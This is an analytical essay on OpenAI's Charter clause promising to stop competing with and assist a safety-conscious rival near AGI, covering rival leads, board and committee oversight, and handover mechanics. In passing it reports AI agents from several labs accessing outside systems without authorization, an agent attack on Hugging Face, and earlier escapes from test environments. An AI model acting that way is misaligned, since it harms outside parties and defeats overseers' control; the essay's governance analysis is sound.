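In OpenAI's phrase "chance of success", "success" probably means building AGI at all, rather than building it first. OpenAI covered the order separately with the words "before we do", which would add almost nothing if success already meant coming first.

If "before we do" means that the rival must be close while OpenAI is still far off, Lab A does not qualify, because OpenAI's 55% odds make it close too. But the phrase may mean only that the rival got close first. In that case, if Lab A's odds passed 50% in March and OpenAI's passed 50% in May, OpenAI would have to help Lab A because of a two-month gap that nobody could measure at the time.

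The words may instead mean that the rival must be on course to finish first. Lab A meets that test, with a 30% chance to OpenAI's 25%. But forecasters disagree by far more than five points, so OpenAI's directors could plausibly deny that Lab A is ahead. They would find it much harder to deny a lead of, say, 50% to 10%, but by then OpenAI would be giving up a race it had nearly lost, and Lab A would have less need of its help.

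### The argument that a rival has already qualified

In March 2026 a post on the blog mlumiste.com argued that the condition had already been met. Its premises are that Altman's own timelines put AGI close enough to satisfy the two-year example and that a public ranking of models shows OpenAI behind. If both are true, a rival is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, so OpenAI should stop competing with it.

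Altman's timelines are appealing evidence because OpenAI can't easily dispute them. It would look foolish telling an attorney general that AGI is distant while its chief executive tells the public that AGI is near. But as the quotations above show, Altman's remarks are too vague to yield a probability, and they mostly concern OpenAI's own progress. If he thinks OpenAI will build AGI within two years, it doesn't follow that a rival will get close before OpenAI does.

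Independent forecasts gave this premise little support in March. In early April, Kokotajlo, who expects AGI sooner than most people, thought even an automated coder was just over two years away. The premise looks much stronger now. Someone making the same argument in December 2026 could cite the AI Futures Project instead of Altman.

The ranking is the weaker premise because public rankings compare models that developers have released, and the race to AGI depends partly on what they have not released. A developer can also lead a ranking for a month because it launched most recently. A higher score on test questions may be weak evidence of which company will first automate most valuable work.

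The argument also needs a premise about the rival's values and care, and no ranking of capabilities can provide that.

### Who leads now?

In November 2026, Anthropic had either a small lead over OpenAI or none, depending on the public measure used. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models were level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but Astra was three points behind on a similar index from the company Artificial Analysis.

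Users' impressions point slightly the same way. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that he found Astra intelligent but in many respects less useful than its predecessor, and that he still used Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Google can't be ruled out either, since Mowshowitz described users' feedback on its Gemini Neon as "remarkably positive" in *AI #196*. He also reports that Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Very little of the world's valuable work consists of proving theorems, though, and Google's systems have been producing proofs too.

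The speed at which each company's AI is improving its own successors matters more. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but this doesn't establish a lead, because there is no equivalent estimate for OpenAI or Google, whose progress may have sped up just as much. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated Astra 6.2 "High" for its ability to improve AI systems. The same blogger quotes Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI. OpenAI has started publishing one internal measure of its progress, called perplexity, and has asked other developers to do the same. Until they do, outsiders can't properly compare the companies.

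The evidence supports a three-way race in which Anthropic may be slightly ahead. A slight lead is enough if "before we do" means any lead at all, but not if the rival must be clearly ahead.

### Value-aligned with what?

"Value-aligned" most naturally means that the rival shares the Charter's aims of making AGI benefit everyone and trying not to concentrate power. OpenAI could judge this from the rival's stated mission, its legal structure and who would profit if it succeeded. The stated mission is weak evidence, because any company can claim good aims.

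The phrase can also have a technical meaning, since AI researchers use "value alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to want what people want. In that sense, a project with admirable founders could still fail the test because nobody knows how to make its AGI safe. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, no developer would meet the condition in this sense, and OpenAI would have no project to assist. But OpenAI applied the phrase to a project rather than to an AI system, which makes the technical meaning less likely.

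On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay containing its most concrete recent statement about values. It said that it would rather go without superintelligence than let humans lose control of their future to get it, and that other leading laboratories should commit to the same. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the essay. As a simple test of a rival's values, a board could ask whether the rival has made this commitment, though such a promise is as easy to write and as hard to verify as a mission statement.

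### How careful is careful enough?

"Safety-conscious" could describe a developer's procedures, its record or its willingness to give something up. A developer with good procedures tests its models, publishes the results in a document called a system card, and lets outsiders check its work. A good record means few serious accidents. Pausing a profitable project is the most convincing sign that a developer takes safety seriously, because the developer gives up money to do it. OpenAI can cite its own pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so that it could work on safety and security.

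Each kind of evidence has problems. Developers write their own system cards. An independent safety rating would be less self-serving, but raters can only grade what they can see. METR had unusually good access at Anthropic, but readers of its report still can't examine the most important data. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for any access, so some critics doubt that it can act as a check on the company.

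In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached outside systems without authorization. The best-known incident was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If one such incident disqualifies a developer, four of the most obvious candidates are ruled out, including OpenAI. A fairer test would consider how much harm each incident did, whether the developer discovered and disclosed it promptly, and what the developer changed afterwards.

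A lot depends on whether the standard for how careful a rival must be is absolute or relative. If it is absolute, OpenAI should help only a developer careful enough to be trusted with AGI. There may be no such developer, in which case they all keep racing and cutting corners. If the standard is relative, OpenAI should help a rival that is at least as careful as OpenAI. This fits OpenAI's stated reason for the clause, which was to leave time for safety precautions, because one middling developer with time to spare may well be safer than two racing each other. But OpenAI could then speed up a careless project just because it was no more careless than OpenAI. A sensible compromise is to require the rival to match OpenAI's standards and show that it would spend the extra time on safety.

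OpenAI may not know enough to make even the relative comparison. In its November essay, it said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI therefore could not honestly say whether a rival is safety-conscious without first seeing the rival's internal safety practices.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta has the weakest case of the three, for reasons that have little to do with its values. Its Muse Wonder model had some excellent benchmark results in October, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, thought Meta had presented them in a suspicious way. The clause doesn't apply to Meta without better evidence that it is ahead of OpenAI.

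Google is a more serious candidate. It has a strong new model, its leaders openly discuss using AI to build better AI, and Mowshowitz called the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model "robust" when it came out, before he had reviewed it in full. Google therefore does reasonably well on procedures. It does less well on values, at least as OpenAI's founders saw them. They started OpenAI partly because they feared what Google's DeepMind might do with AGI, and they would have been amazed to learn that their promise might one day require them to help Google. But that fear is poor evidence about Google in 2026, and a board would need something more recent.

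Anthropic fits the clause best. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 because they thought laboratories that cared about safety should be at the frontier. It has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. It has also taken some unilateral steps towards the AI legislation that Amodei, its chief executive, wants. OpenAI has now also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, so the two companies no longer differ much in the outside access they allow.

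There are real objections. Anthropic's founders hoped that competing on safety would lead rivals to raise their own standards in a "race to the top", but the blogger Dubach argues that what the company has become conflicts with that hope. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it too has investors who want it to win. Some critics also accuse it of planning to hand power over to AI systems, which OpenAI's November essay says no laboratory should do. Amodei has replied to these critics at length. Mowshowitz instead criticizes Anthropic because he thinks it has no plan at all.

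These objections probably don't disqualify Anthropic on a relative standard. OpenAI has large investors of its own, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in October it fired three safety researchers without what Mowshowitz considered a good explanation. If OpenAI's directors wanted to deny that Anthropic had met the condition, their best argument would be that Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, because an argument from Anthropic's safety record would invite a comparison with OpenAI's.

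## Who would decide?

OpenAI did not specify in the Charter who would make the decision. It wrote about what "we" would do, and in 2018 "we" meant a small nonprofit with a single board. Today it could mean the company's executives, its board, the Foundation's board or a committee of that board. Two attorneys general could dispute their decision. OpenAI could also create an outside panel to decide instead.

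| Possible judge | Main power on paper | View of a rival's unpublished work | What a "yes" could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's executives | Run the company and advise its board | Almost none | Their position, and the value of stakes in OpenAI's suppliers |
| OpenAI Group board | Can commit the company to an agreement | Almost none | The business it directs |
| Foundation board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | Almost none | Much of the Foundation's wealth |
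| Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Almost none | Nothing as a committee, though members may have outside interests |
| Attorneys general | Can sue | Little, unless the rival cooperates or a court orders it to | Jobs and tax revenue, in California's case |
| Outside panel | Only what OpenAI grants it | Whatever the rival agrees to show | Future access to laboratories |

### The executives and the company's board

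OpenAI's executives would probably face the question first, since they know most about the company's own progress and decide much of what reaches the board. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described an internal Safety Advisory Group that evaluates the risks and safeguards of OpenAI's models and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. OpenAI has not publicly given anyone the job of judging how close a rival is to AGI.

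The executives also have reason to believe that OpenAI is ahead. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Someone who expects that would find it hard to believe that a rival will get there first.

Some of them would also lose money. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners wrote using records from Musk's lawsuit, puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. He and Brockman, OpenAI's president, own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped competing to build AGI, it might need far fewer chips.

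OpenAI Group's board has the formal power to commit the company to an agreement with a rival, but it would need the Foundation's approval for a merger or a sale of material assets. The mission-only rule would apply only if the directors treated the decision as a safety and security issue.

The Charter puts the clause under "Long-term safety", which supports calling the decision a matter of safety and security. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as safety and security, as Not For Private Gain points out. The directors could therefore call the decision a commercial one, and in doing so they would choose which rule governs it.

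The restructuring agreements require a majority of directors to be independent, meaning they have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the company's board decides who qualifies. In October 2025, Obsolete wrote that four of the eight directors plausibly didn't. One was Altman, an employee, and the other three ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to benefit from its success.

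Directors who voted to carry out the promise would have some protection from angry investors, especially if the Foundation supported them. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted the 26% stake it received in the reorganisation against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's.

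### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's board is the most powerful candidate to decide, because it can protect company directors who want to keep the promise and dismiss those who refuse. The Foundation's own directors owe their duties to the mission and the public.

The Foundation may be able to order some assistance. The California Department of Justice's memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is needed, the Foundation board's view prevails. The board could argue that its mission now requires helping a rival, and ask for engineers or models for that purpose.

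Nobody has tested this reading, and the same paragraph weakens it by requiring that any access to advanced research and intellectual property preserve its value to OpenAI. Giving a competitor OpenAI's best model would reduce that value. Lending staff might be easier to defend.

The Foundation's board would mostly be reviewing its own members' work. In October 2025, eight of its nine directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. Christiano was appointed that September, about six weeks before the restructuring agreements' deadline for adding a second director who served only on the Foundation's board.

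The number of directors with two sets of duties has therefore risen from eight of nine to nine of 11, though their share of the board has fallen slightly. Kolter and Christiano could bring up the clause, but would need at least four of the other nine directors to join them for a majority of the full board.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the overlap between the boards is less of a problem because attorneys general can enforce the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission. The agreements also require annual training for directors who serve on both boards. The overlap has an advantage too, since directors who sit on the company's board know far more about its work than outsiders would. But a director who has just voted in good faith on one board to keep competing is unlikely to reach the opposite conclusion on the other.

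The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Not For Private Gain put its holding at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worries that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The same incentive would discourage it from invoking the clause. In principle a charity should give up money when its mission demands it, but the directors could always say that the money does more good in their hands.

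The Foundation is also not set up to study rivals. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization". It had no staff working on AI safety research.

### What can the Safety and Security Committee order?

On the Foundation's board, the Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power over the company's AI systems. Delaware's announcement of the restructuring terms (Delaware News, 2025) describes it as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues". The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The company must also give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the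 committee's authority.

The committee has used these powers. Kolter, who chairs it, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or what worried the committee.

The committee probably can't order OpenAI to help a competitor. The memorandum lets it require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, which suggests that a halt was meant to be the strongest order it could give. Its oversight covers only the practices of OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls. An approval right lets the committee refuse what OpenAI proposes, but not make OpenAI propose to assist a rival.

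Sending a rival the weights of an advanced model (the numbers that encode what it has learned) is plainly a security matter, so the committee could use its approval right to block the transfer even after both boards had agreed to it.

The best argument that the committee is stronger than it appears is that nobody outside OpenAI knows the full extent of its authority. The Foundation's board defined the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI has published neither that document nor the contract that grants the approval right. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded in November 2025, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that if members can define safety and security for themselves, they could put almost any constraint on releases.

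If he is right, the committee could refuse to approve any new model until the company reached an agreement with the rival. That would give the committee a strong bargaining position, but it wouldn't be an order to assist. It also might not stop OpenAI from competing, because a company can keep training models and using them to speed up its own research without releasing them. The published terms don't make clear whether the committee can halt that work.

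In November 2025 the committee had four members: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All but Kolter also sat on the company's board. D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who worked on Not For Private Gain's reports, told 80,000 Hours that it wasn't "crazy to think that this is quite a good" team. He was more worried that four part-time directors would have to do the job without staff. Ten months later his group found no public evidence that anyone worked for the committee full time.

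As chair, Kolter can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the board's regular information, plus anything else it is given about safety and security. This information is about OpenAI, and even there it may not be enough. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. If the committee might not hear promptly about problems inside OpenAI, it is badly placed to judge secret progress at Anthropic or Google.

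### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have no financial stake in OpenAI, and they can go to court. The Foundation's directors must be available to meet California's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available quarterly. At one of those meetings, an attorney general could ask whether OpenAI thinks any rival has met the condition.

Checking the answer would be harder. California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. That would cover a proposed merger with a rival, but the state would have to pay for its own experts to review a decision by OpenAI that no rival qualified.

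California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows what an attorney general can do once he believes something has gone wrong. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But he sued four months after the attack, over events that OpenAI and outside investigators had already described in detail. To enforce the clause, he would have to persuade a judge to accept a forecast about a different company, and a similar delay would use up a sixth of a two-year window.

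Bonta would also face political risks. His memorandum with OpenAI credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy. Before the deal, OpenAI executives had suggested the company might leave the state, although Altman later said he had assured Bonta it wouldn't. An elected official might hesitate to tell one of the state's best-known employers to stop competing.

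Federal regulators may be able to see more. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. So a government agency can compel two rivals to disclose information they would not share with each other. But the commission is investigating possible harm to consumers and has no role in applying OpenAI's Charter.

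### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI has had one agreement that depended on someone deciding whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) traces its wording over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once AGI existed. The Charter defined AGI but included no test for it, and OpenAI would declare when AGI had been reached.

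This gave OpenAI an interest in declaring AGI early, because OpenAI would then escape the licence. The two companies later adopted a financial test. Under a 2023 agreement, first reported by The Information, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something else. A system could outperform people at most jobs yet earn little because competitors sold similar systems cheaply. The test also required only the ability to generate the profits, so somebody still had to judge whether a system had that ability.

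In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. They also made Microsoft's rights depend less on that decision. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's technology until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, while its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

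In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, they announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the clause was dead. The panel had existed on paper for six months, and there is no public sign that it ever ruled on anything.

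The panel may have been dropped more for commercial reasons than because it failed. Still, Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and did not leave the decision to the party that would gain from it. It could insist on a number, then a panel and finally fixed dates because OpenAI needed its agreement. Nobody has similar leverage over OpenAI under the stop-and-assist clause, including the public, which is supposed to benefit but has no part in the negotiations.

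OpenAI stood to gain by telling Microsoft that AGI had arrived, but it would lose by admitting that a rival was about to build it. A panel like Microsoft's would be little help, since its job was to check declarations that OpenAI chose to make, and OpenAI could avoid a check by saying nothing. A panel for the stop-and-assist clause would need the right to open an inquiry on its own initiative or at the request of a rival or an attorney general.

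An expert panel for the stop-and-assist clause would also have a harder job than Microsoft's panel, because it would have to predict what another company was about to build. Microsoft's panel would have examined a system that already existed, at a company that wanted the panel to see it. OpenAI and Microsoft eventually replaced the panel's judgement with dates, but that wouldn't work here because no date fixed in advance can reflect a rival's progress.

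### Could outsiders do it?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would examine OpenAI's work from inside the company. OpenAI's rules for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a panel of judges would need rules on the same subjects.

The assessors can see unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than the Foundation's directors are known to have. But the assessors' job is to study whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, and they have no authority to decide how close anyone is to AGI.

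METR is the most interesting of the four because it has also worked inside Anthropic. Its staff may be better placed than anyone else to compare the two companies, if both allowed it, and they have no stake in which one wins. But METR could lose its access if it found that OpenAI should stop competing.

### Why the rival has to take part

OpenAI could stop competing without asking anyone outside the company. But it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and would have to see the rival's secret work to judge whether the project qualified.

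A rival would have good reasons to keep its secrets. Anthropic, for example, might show OpenAI its unreleased models, computing plans and safety test results, only for OpenAI to conclude that Anthropic didn't qualify. OpenAI would then go back to competing, knowing what Anthropic was about to do. An intermediary that both companies trusted could reduce this risk by examining the evidence in confidence and telling OpenAI only whether the condition was met.

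OpenAI couldn't rely on the rival's own account of how close it was to AGI. A company that was well short of AGI might exaggerate its progress to persuade its strongest competitor to drop out. One that was close might understate its progress to avoid attention from governments, or because it didn't want OpenAI's staff and conditions.

OpenAI would also want to inspect the rival's work before it stopped competing, because stopping might be impossible to undo. The rival would want OpenAI to stop first, because otherwise the rival would be showing its best work to a competitor. They could move in stages. For example, OpenAI could pause a training run in return for a first look at the rival's safety tests. But they would need to negotiate those stages before either was close to AGI, while they still had time and neither knew which would be asked to stop.

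## What would stopping and assisting involve?

Once OpenAI had decided that a rival qualified, the clause would require it both to stop competing with the rival and to assist it. OpenAI could do either without the other. It could shut down its own work and give the rival no help, or help the rival with safety while still competing with it, as leading laboratories already do to some extent.

### What would OpenAI have to stop?

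OpenAI sells products, trains new models, does research aimed at AGI, and bids for scarce researchers, chips and capital. "Stop competing" could mean stopping any of these.

Withdrawing OpenAI's products is probably the worst way to interpret the promise to stop competing. OpenAI would lose most of its revenue. Its customers would take their money to other developers, who could spend it on training, and the race might even speed up.

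OpenAI could instead keep its products and give up only its research towards AGI, but nobody could clearly separate the two. A better coding model, for example, is both a better product and a step towards AI that improves AI. OpenAI could therefore continue most of its research by calling it product development.

Ending frontier training runs, the large computing jobs that produce OpenAI's most capable models, would be easier to define and to check, because each run uses a great many chips. OpenAI would keep its current products, though customers would gradually leave as the models aged. It has shown that it can stop at short notice. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman describe the company's September 2026 pause as damaging to its competitive position. But OpenAI kept its staff, chips and research throughout that pause, ready to resume. A lasting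 halt would also have to cover research into better training methods, or OpenAI could return to the frontier with a single run.

If OpenAI stopped bidding for staff, chips and capital, some of these would go to the qualifying project and some to less careful developers. OpenAI would still be bound by its contract with Cerebras.

Under the reading that best fits OpenAI's stated worry about a "late-stage" race, the company should end frontier training and the research behind it but keep selling its existing models. It would still be competing for customers, which a strict reader could object to, but old models don't bring AGI closer, and the revenue could pay for its assistance to the other project.

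If OpenAI were in second place and stopped competing, the leader would gain the time between OpenAI and the next competitor. Suppose Lab A is one month ahead of OpenAI and two months ahead of Lab B. Lab A can spend one extra month on testing before OpenAI catches up. If OpenAI drops out, Lab A can spend two months before Lab B catches up, a gain of one month. If OpenAI were third, its departure would gain the leader no time. In a race as close as the one in late 2026, stopping alone would probably not gain much time.

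There is little evidence that one company's restraint leads others to hold back. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all announced products on 7 or 8 October. These launches are only weak evidence that the companies didn't slow down, since companies train models well before they sell them, but no company seems to have held back because of OpenAI.

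A shared limit would avoid this problem, because a developer that slowed down would not be overtaken. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested either a government-backed project that many existing efforts would join or an agreed cap on how fast AI capabilities grow each year. In the principles Altman published in April 2026, quoted in The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, OpenAI expects to work at times with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Under that plan OpenAI would eventually continue its own project, but the clause would have it stop.

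By September 2026 OpenAI was discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A spokesperson said the talks dated back to July, when DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing or halting development, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

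### What would count as help?

The easiest way to help would be to share safety research, but OpenAI already promises elsewhere in the Charter to drive "the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". If everyone is supposed to get that research anyway, "start assisting" must mean something more.

The table lists the main possibilities, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has estimated what the possibilities would cost.

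| Form of help | Cost to OpenAI | Could OpenAI take it back? | Would it speed up the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Very low | No | A little |
| Testing the rival's models | Low | Yes, by ending the tests | No |
| Lending safety staff | Moderate | Mostly, though the rival keeps what it learned from them | Somewhat |
| Handing over model weights | Moderate, mainly in lost secrets | No | A lot, if OpenAI is close behind |
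| Lending computing capacity | High | Yes, for future use | A lot |
| Giving money | As high as the sum | Not once the rival has spent it | A lot |
| Merging | OpenAI's independence | Hardly | Most of all |

Stopping would make some of the assistance easier to give. If OpenAI ended its frontier training, many of its research chips would sit idle, and its trade secrets would be worth less to it because it would no longer be competing to build AGI.

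Computing capacity looks like the most useful thing OpenAI could lend, since OpenAI could switch the chips off later. It could also insist that the rival use them only for safety tests, but the rival could easily get around that condition. If OpenAI lent 10,000 chips for testing, the rival could move 10,000 of its own from testing to training. To prevent this, OpenAI would need to know how much testing the rival had already planned and require it to do more.

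Model weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall. A licence could forbid the rival to use them after a certain date, but the rival's researchers would still remember what they had learned. OpenAI could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let the rival use the model remotely. This would be enough for many purposes, and OpenAI could still cut off access.

Speeding up the rival can improve safety if the rival spends the time it gains on safety work. Suppose Lab A is 12 months from AGI and Lab B is 14, and OpenAI's help would let Lab A work one and a half times as fast. Lab A would then finish in eight months, with a six-month lead over Lab B instead of two. It could spend all six months on safety and still release its AGI no later than Lab B. But if it released in month eight with no more testing than before, OpenAI would have brought AGI forward by four months without improving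 safety. So any agreement to provide computing capacity, money or model weights needs to specify how the rival will use the time it gains.

That is a good reason to start with testing and safety staff, because OpenAI can withdraw them and they do little to speed up the rival. A merger should come last because it is hard to undo.

### What have rivals already shared?

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous tendencies, such as helping criminals or undermining human oversight. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have blocked the other's tests, and they exchanged results before publication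 to avoid misunderstandings.

Each company tested only the other's models that were already public, through the interface that ordinary software developers use, so neither needed the other's weights. Anthropic's researchers could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, and GPT-5 was not yet available. They left out o3-pro only because it didn't work with their tools.

The tests still produced useful results. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests from simulated users, such as for advice on attacking sporting events. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. In OpenAI's tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

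Some of the exercise's limits would matter more in a real handover. Anthropic used a version of Claude to score the conversations, mostly without showing it which model it was grading. Hiding the model's identity was sensible, but a company deciding whether to hand over its chips would want a scorer that its rival hadn't built. OpenAI said that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched problems it was already working on. The exercise was a good check on what OpenAI already knew about its models, but neither company had to reveal what it was about to build.

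Firms also share information more broadly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

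The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum also said that the arrangement protects intellectual property, so members presumably kept their most valuable methods to themselves. The Forum was assessing its own project and didn't disclose how much each firm had contributed.

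The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* includes "model autonomy" in its category of dangerous capabilities. In principle, a developer could use the Forum's information-sharing channel to warn rivals that its systems could now do much of their work without people. But sharing is voluntary, and a developer in the lead has commercial reasons to keep quiet. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer protections to encourage companies to share.

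OpenAI could build on both arrangements to test a rival's models and pass on warnings. Neither required anyone to stop competing or to lend chips and staff, so OpenAI could learn little from them about how to provide more expensive kinds of help.

### How a handover might go

In this illustrative scenario, every date and number about the laboratories is invented. It is January, and Lab A is 12 months from AGI. Lab B is 14 months away and has a poor safety record. OpenAI is between them.

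Both of OpenAI's boards find that Lab A meets the clause's condition. Because forecasts change, they set the finding to lapse after six months unless they renew it. They also keep it secret. The first risk is that the news could leak before Lab A has agreed to anything. OpenAI's employees would then start looking for other jobs and its customers for other suppliers, which would weaken OpenAI as a competitor without helping anyone.

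In February, OpenAI approaches Lab A through an intermediary, who asks to examine the lab's unreleased models and safety work. Evaluators who already know both companies are the obvious candidates for this role, but a measure under discussion could rule them out. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. The measure would prevent evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

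*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. A similar system might let Lab A prove something about its model without handing it over. It would be less useful for judging Lab A's plans or whether its managers listen to their safety staff.

Lab A might refuse OpenAI's help, as Anthropic refused a merger when OpenAI's board proposed one in 2023. It might not need the help, or might not accept OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI would then have nobody to assist, but it could still stop competing. Its directors would be tempted to treat the refusal as releasing them from both duties.

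Suppose Lab A is interested. In March the two companies arrange a standstill while they negotiate. OpenAI wants both to stop frontier training for 60 days. Lab A refuses, because 60 days is its whole lead over Lab B, which is not part of the standstill. They agree that OpenAI will pause, while Lab A will keep training but let inspectors in. If the talks collapse, OpenAI will have lost two months of training and Lab A will have lost almost nothing.

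The agreement takes until the start of June. OpenAI is in a weak bargaining position because it has already promised to stop, so Lab A doesn't have to offer anything in return for that. OpenAI can bargain only with its help, so it offers staff and computing capacity on condition that Lab A uses the time it gains to work on safety before releasing anything.

The delay has already used up nearly a third of the time the deal would have given Lab A for safety work. Lab A has seven months of work left, which will take a little under five months at one and a half times the speed. It will finish a bit more than four months ahead of Lab B, but would have finished six months ahead if help had come in January. This assumes that competition lawyers, investors and business partners haven't added further delays.

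OpenAI then sends its safety staff, followed by computing capacity. It can't order employees to work for another company, and some refuse. A few have moral objections to Lab A, and others don't want to give up their OpenAI shares. The worst outcome would be for some of those who refuse to join Lab B, which would strengthen the project OpenAI most wanted to hold back.

Existing customers also limit what OpenAI can lend. If it uses half its chips to run products for people who have paid for them, it can lend at most the other half unless it breaks contracts or makes its products slower. It will also need to keep some of its engineers, because old models still need security fixes.

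Lab A also asks for the weights of OpenAI's best model. Keeping copies at both companies would give a thief two places to steal them from. If each company had a 5% chance of a theft in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of a theft from at least one would be almost 10%. OpenAI offers remote access instead. Lab A accepts, though it complains that some of its experiments need the weights themselves.

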